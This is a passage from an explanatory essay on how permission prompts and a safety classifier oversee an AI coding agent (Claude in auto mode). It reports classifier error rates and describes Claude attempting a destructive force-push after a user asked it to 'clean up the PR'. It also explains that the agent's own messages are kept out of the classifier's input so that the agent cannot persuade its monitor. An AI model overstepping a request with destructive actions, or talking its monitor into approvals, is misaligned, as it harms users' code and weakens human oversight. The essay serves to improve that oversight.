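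If one in 1,000 actions reaching the classifier were dangerous, 100,000 actions would include 100 dangerous ones. At the error rates in the table, the classifier would block 83 of those and about 400 harmless actions, so about one in six blocked actions would be dangerous. This calculation combines results from two different tests, but it shows why a 97% approval rate would be alarming for these requests when it might be harmless for ordinary ones. Anthropic does not appear to have published the actual approval rate for these requests.

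The classifier's mistakes also suggest that these prompts should include the user's original request and the harm the action could do. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and Claude tried a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. The user can judge whether the request covered a force-push if the prompt explains what one does. Such a prompt might read, "You asked me to clean up the pull request. This will replace its history on the server, and your colleagues' recent changes may be lost." A reason code such as `GIT-FORCE-PUSH` would leave out both the request and the possible loss.

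Somebody still has to check that such a sentence is accurate. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages and descriptions of its actions from the classifier's input so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Including Claude's messages and the results of its tool calls made the classifier worse at catching actions that went too far. People may respond differently, but products that show reviewers the agent's own description protect them less than Anthropic protects its classifier. Trusted software can instead take the request from the conversation and the consequence from the recorded action.

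Showing fewer prompts also means each one can be longer without taking more of the user's time overall. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 seconds with the ledger. At that pace, 50 short prompts would take more than 13 minutes, while 8 detailed ones would take less than 5. Someone who saw only 8 might also be less habituated to them, although nobody has tested this with agent prompts.

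People will still make some of the most consequential decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. It also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to go ahead must run the command themselves or leave auto mode. In manual mode, the last check before the data leaves is an ordinary permission prompt, which for a shell command is usually one line of raw text.
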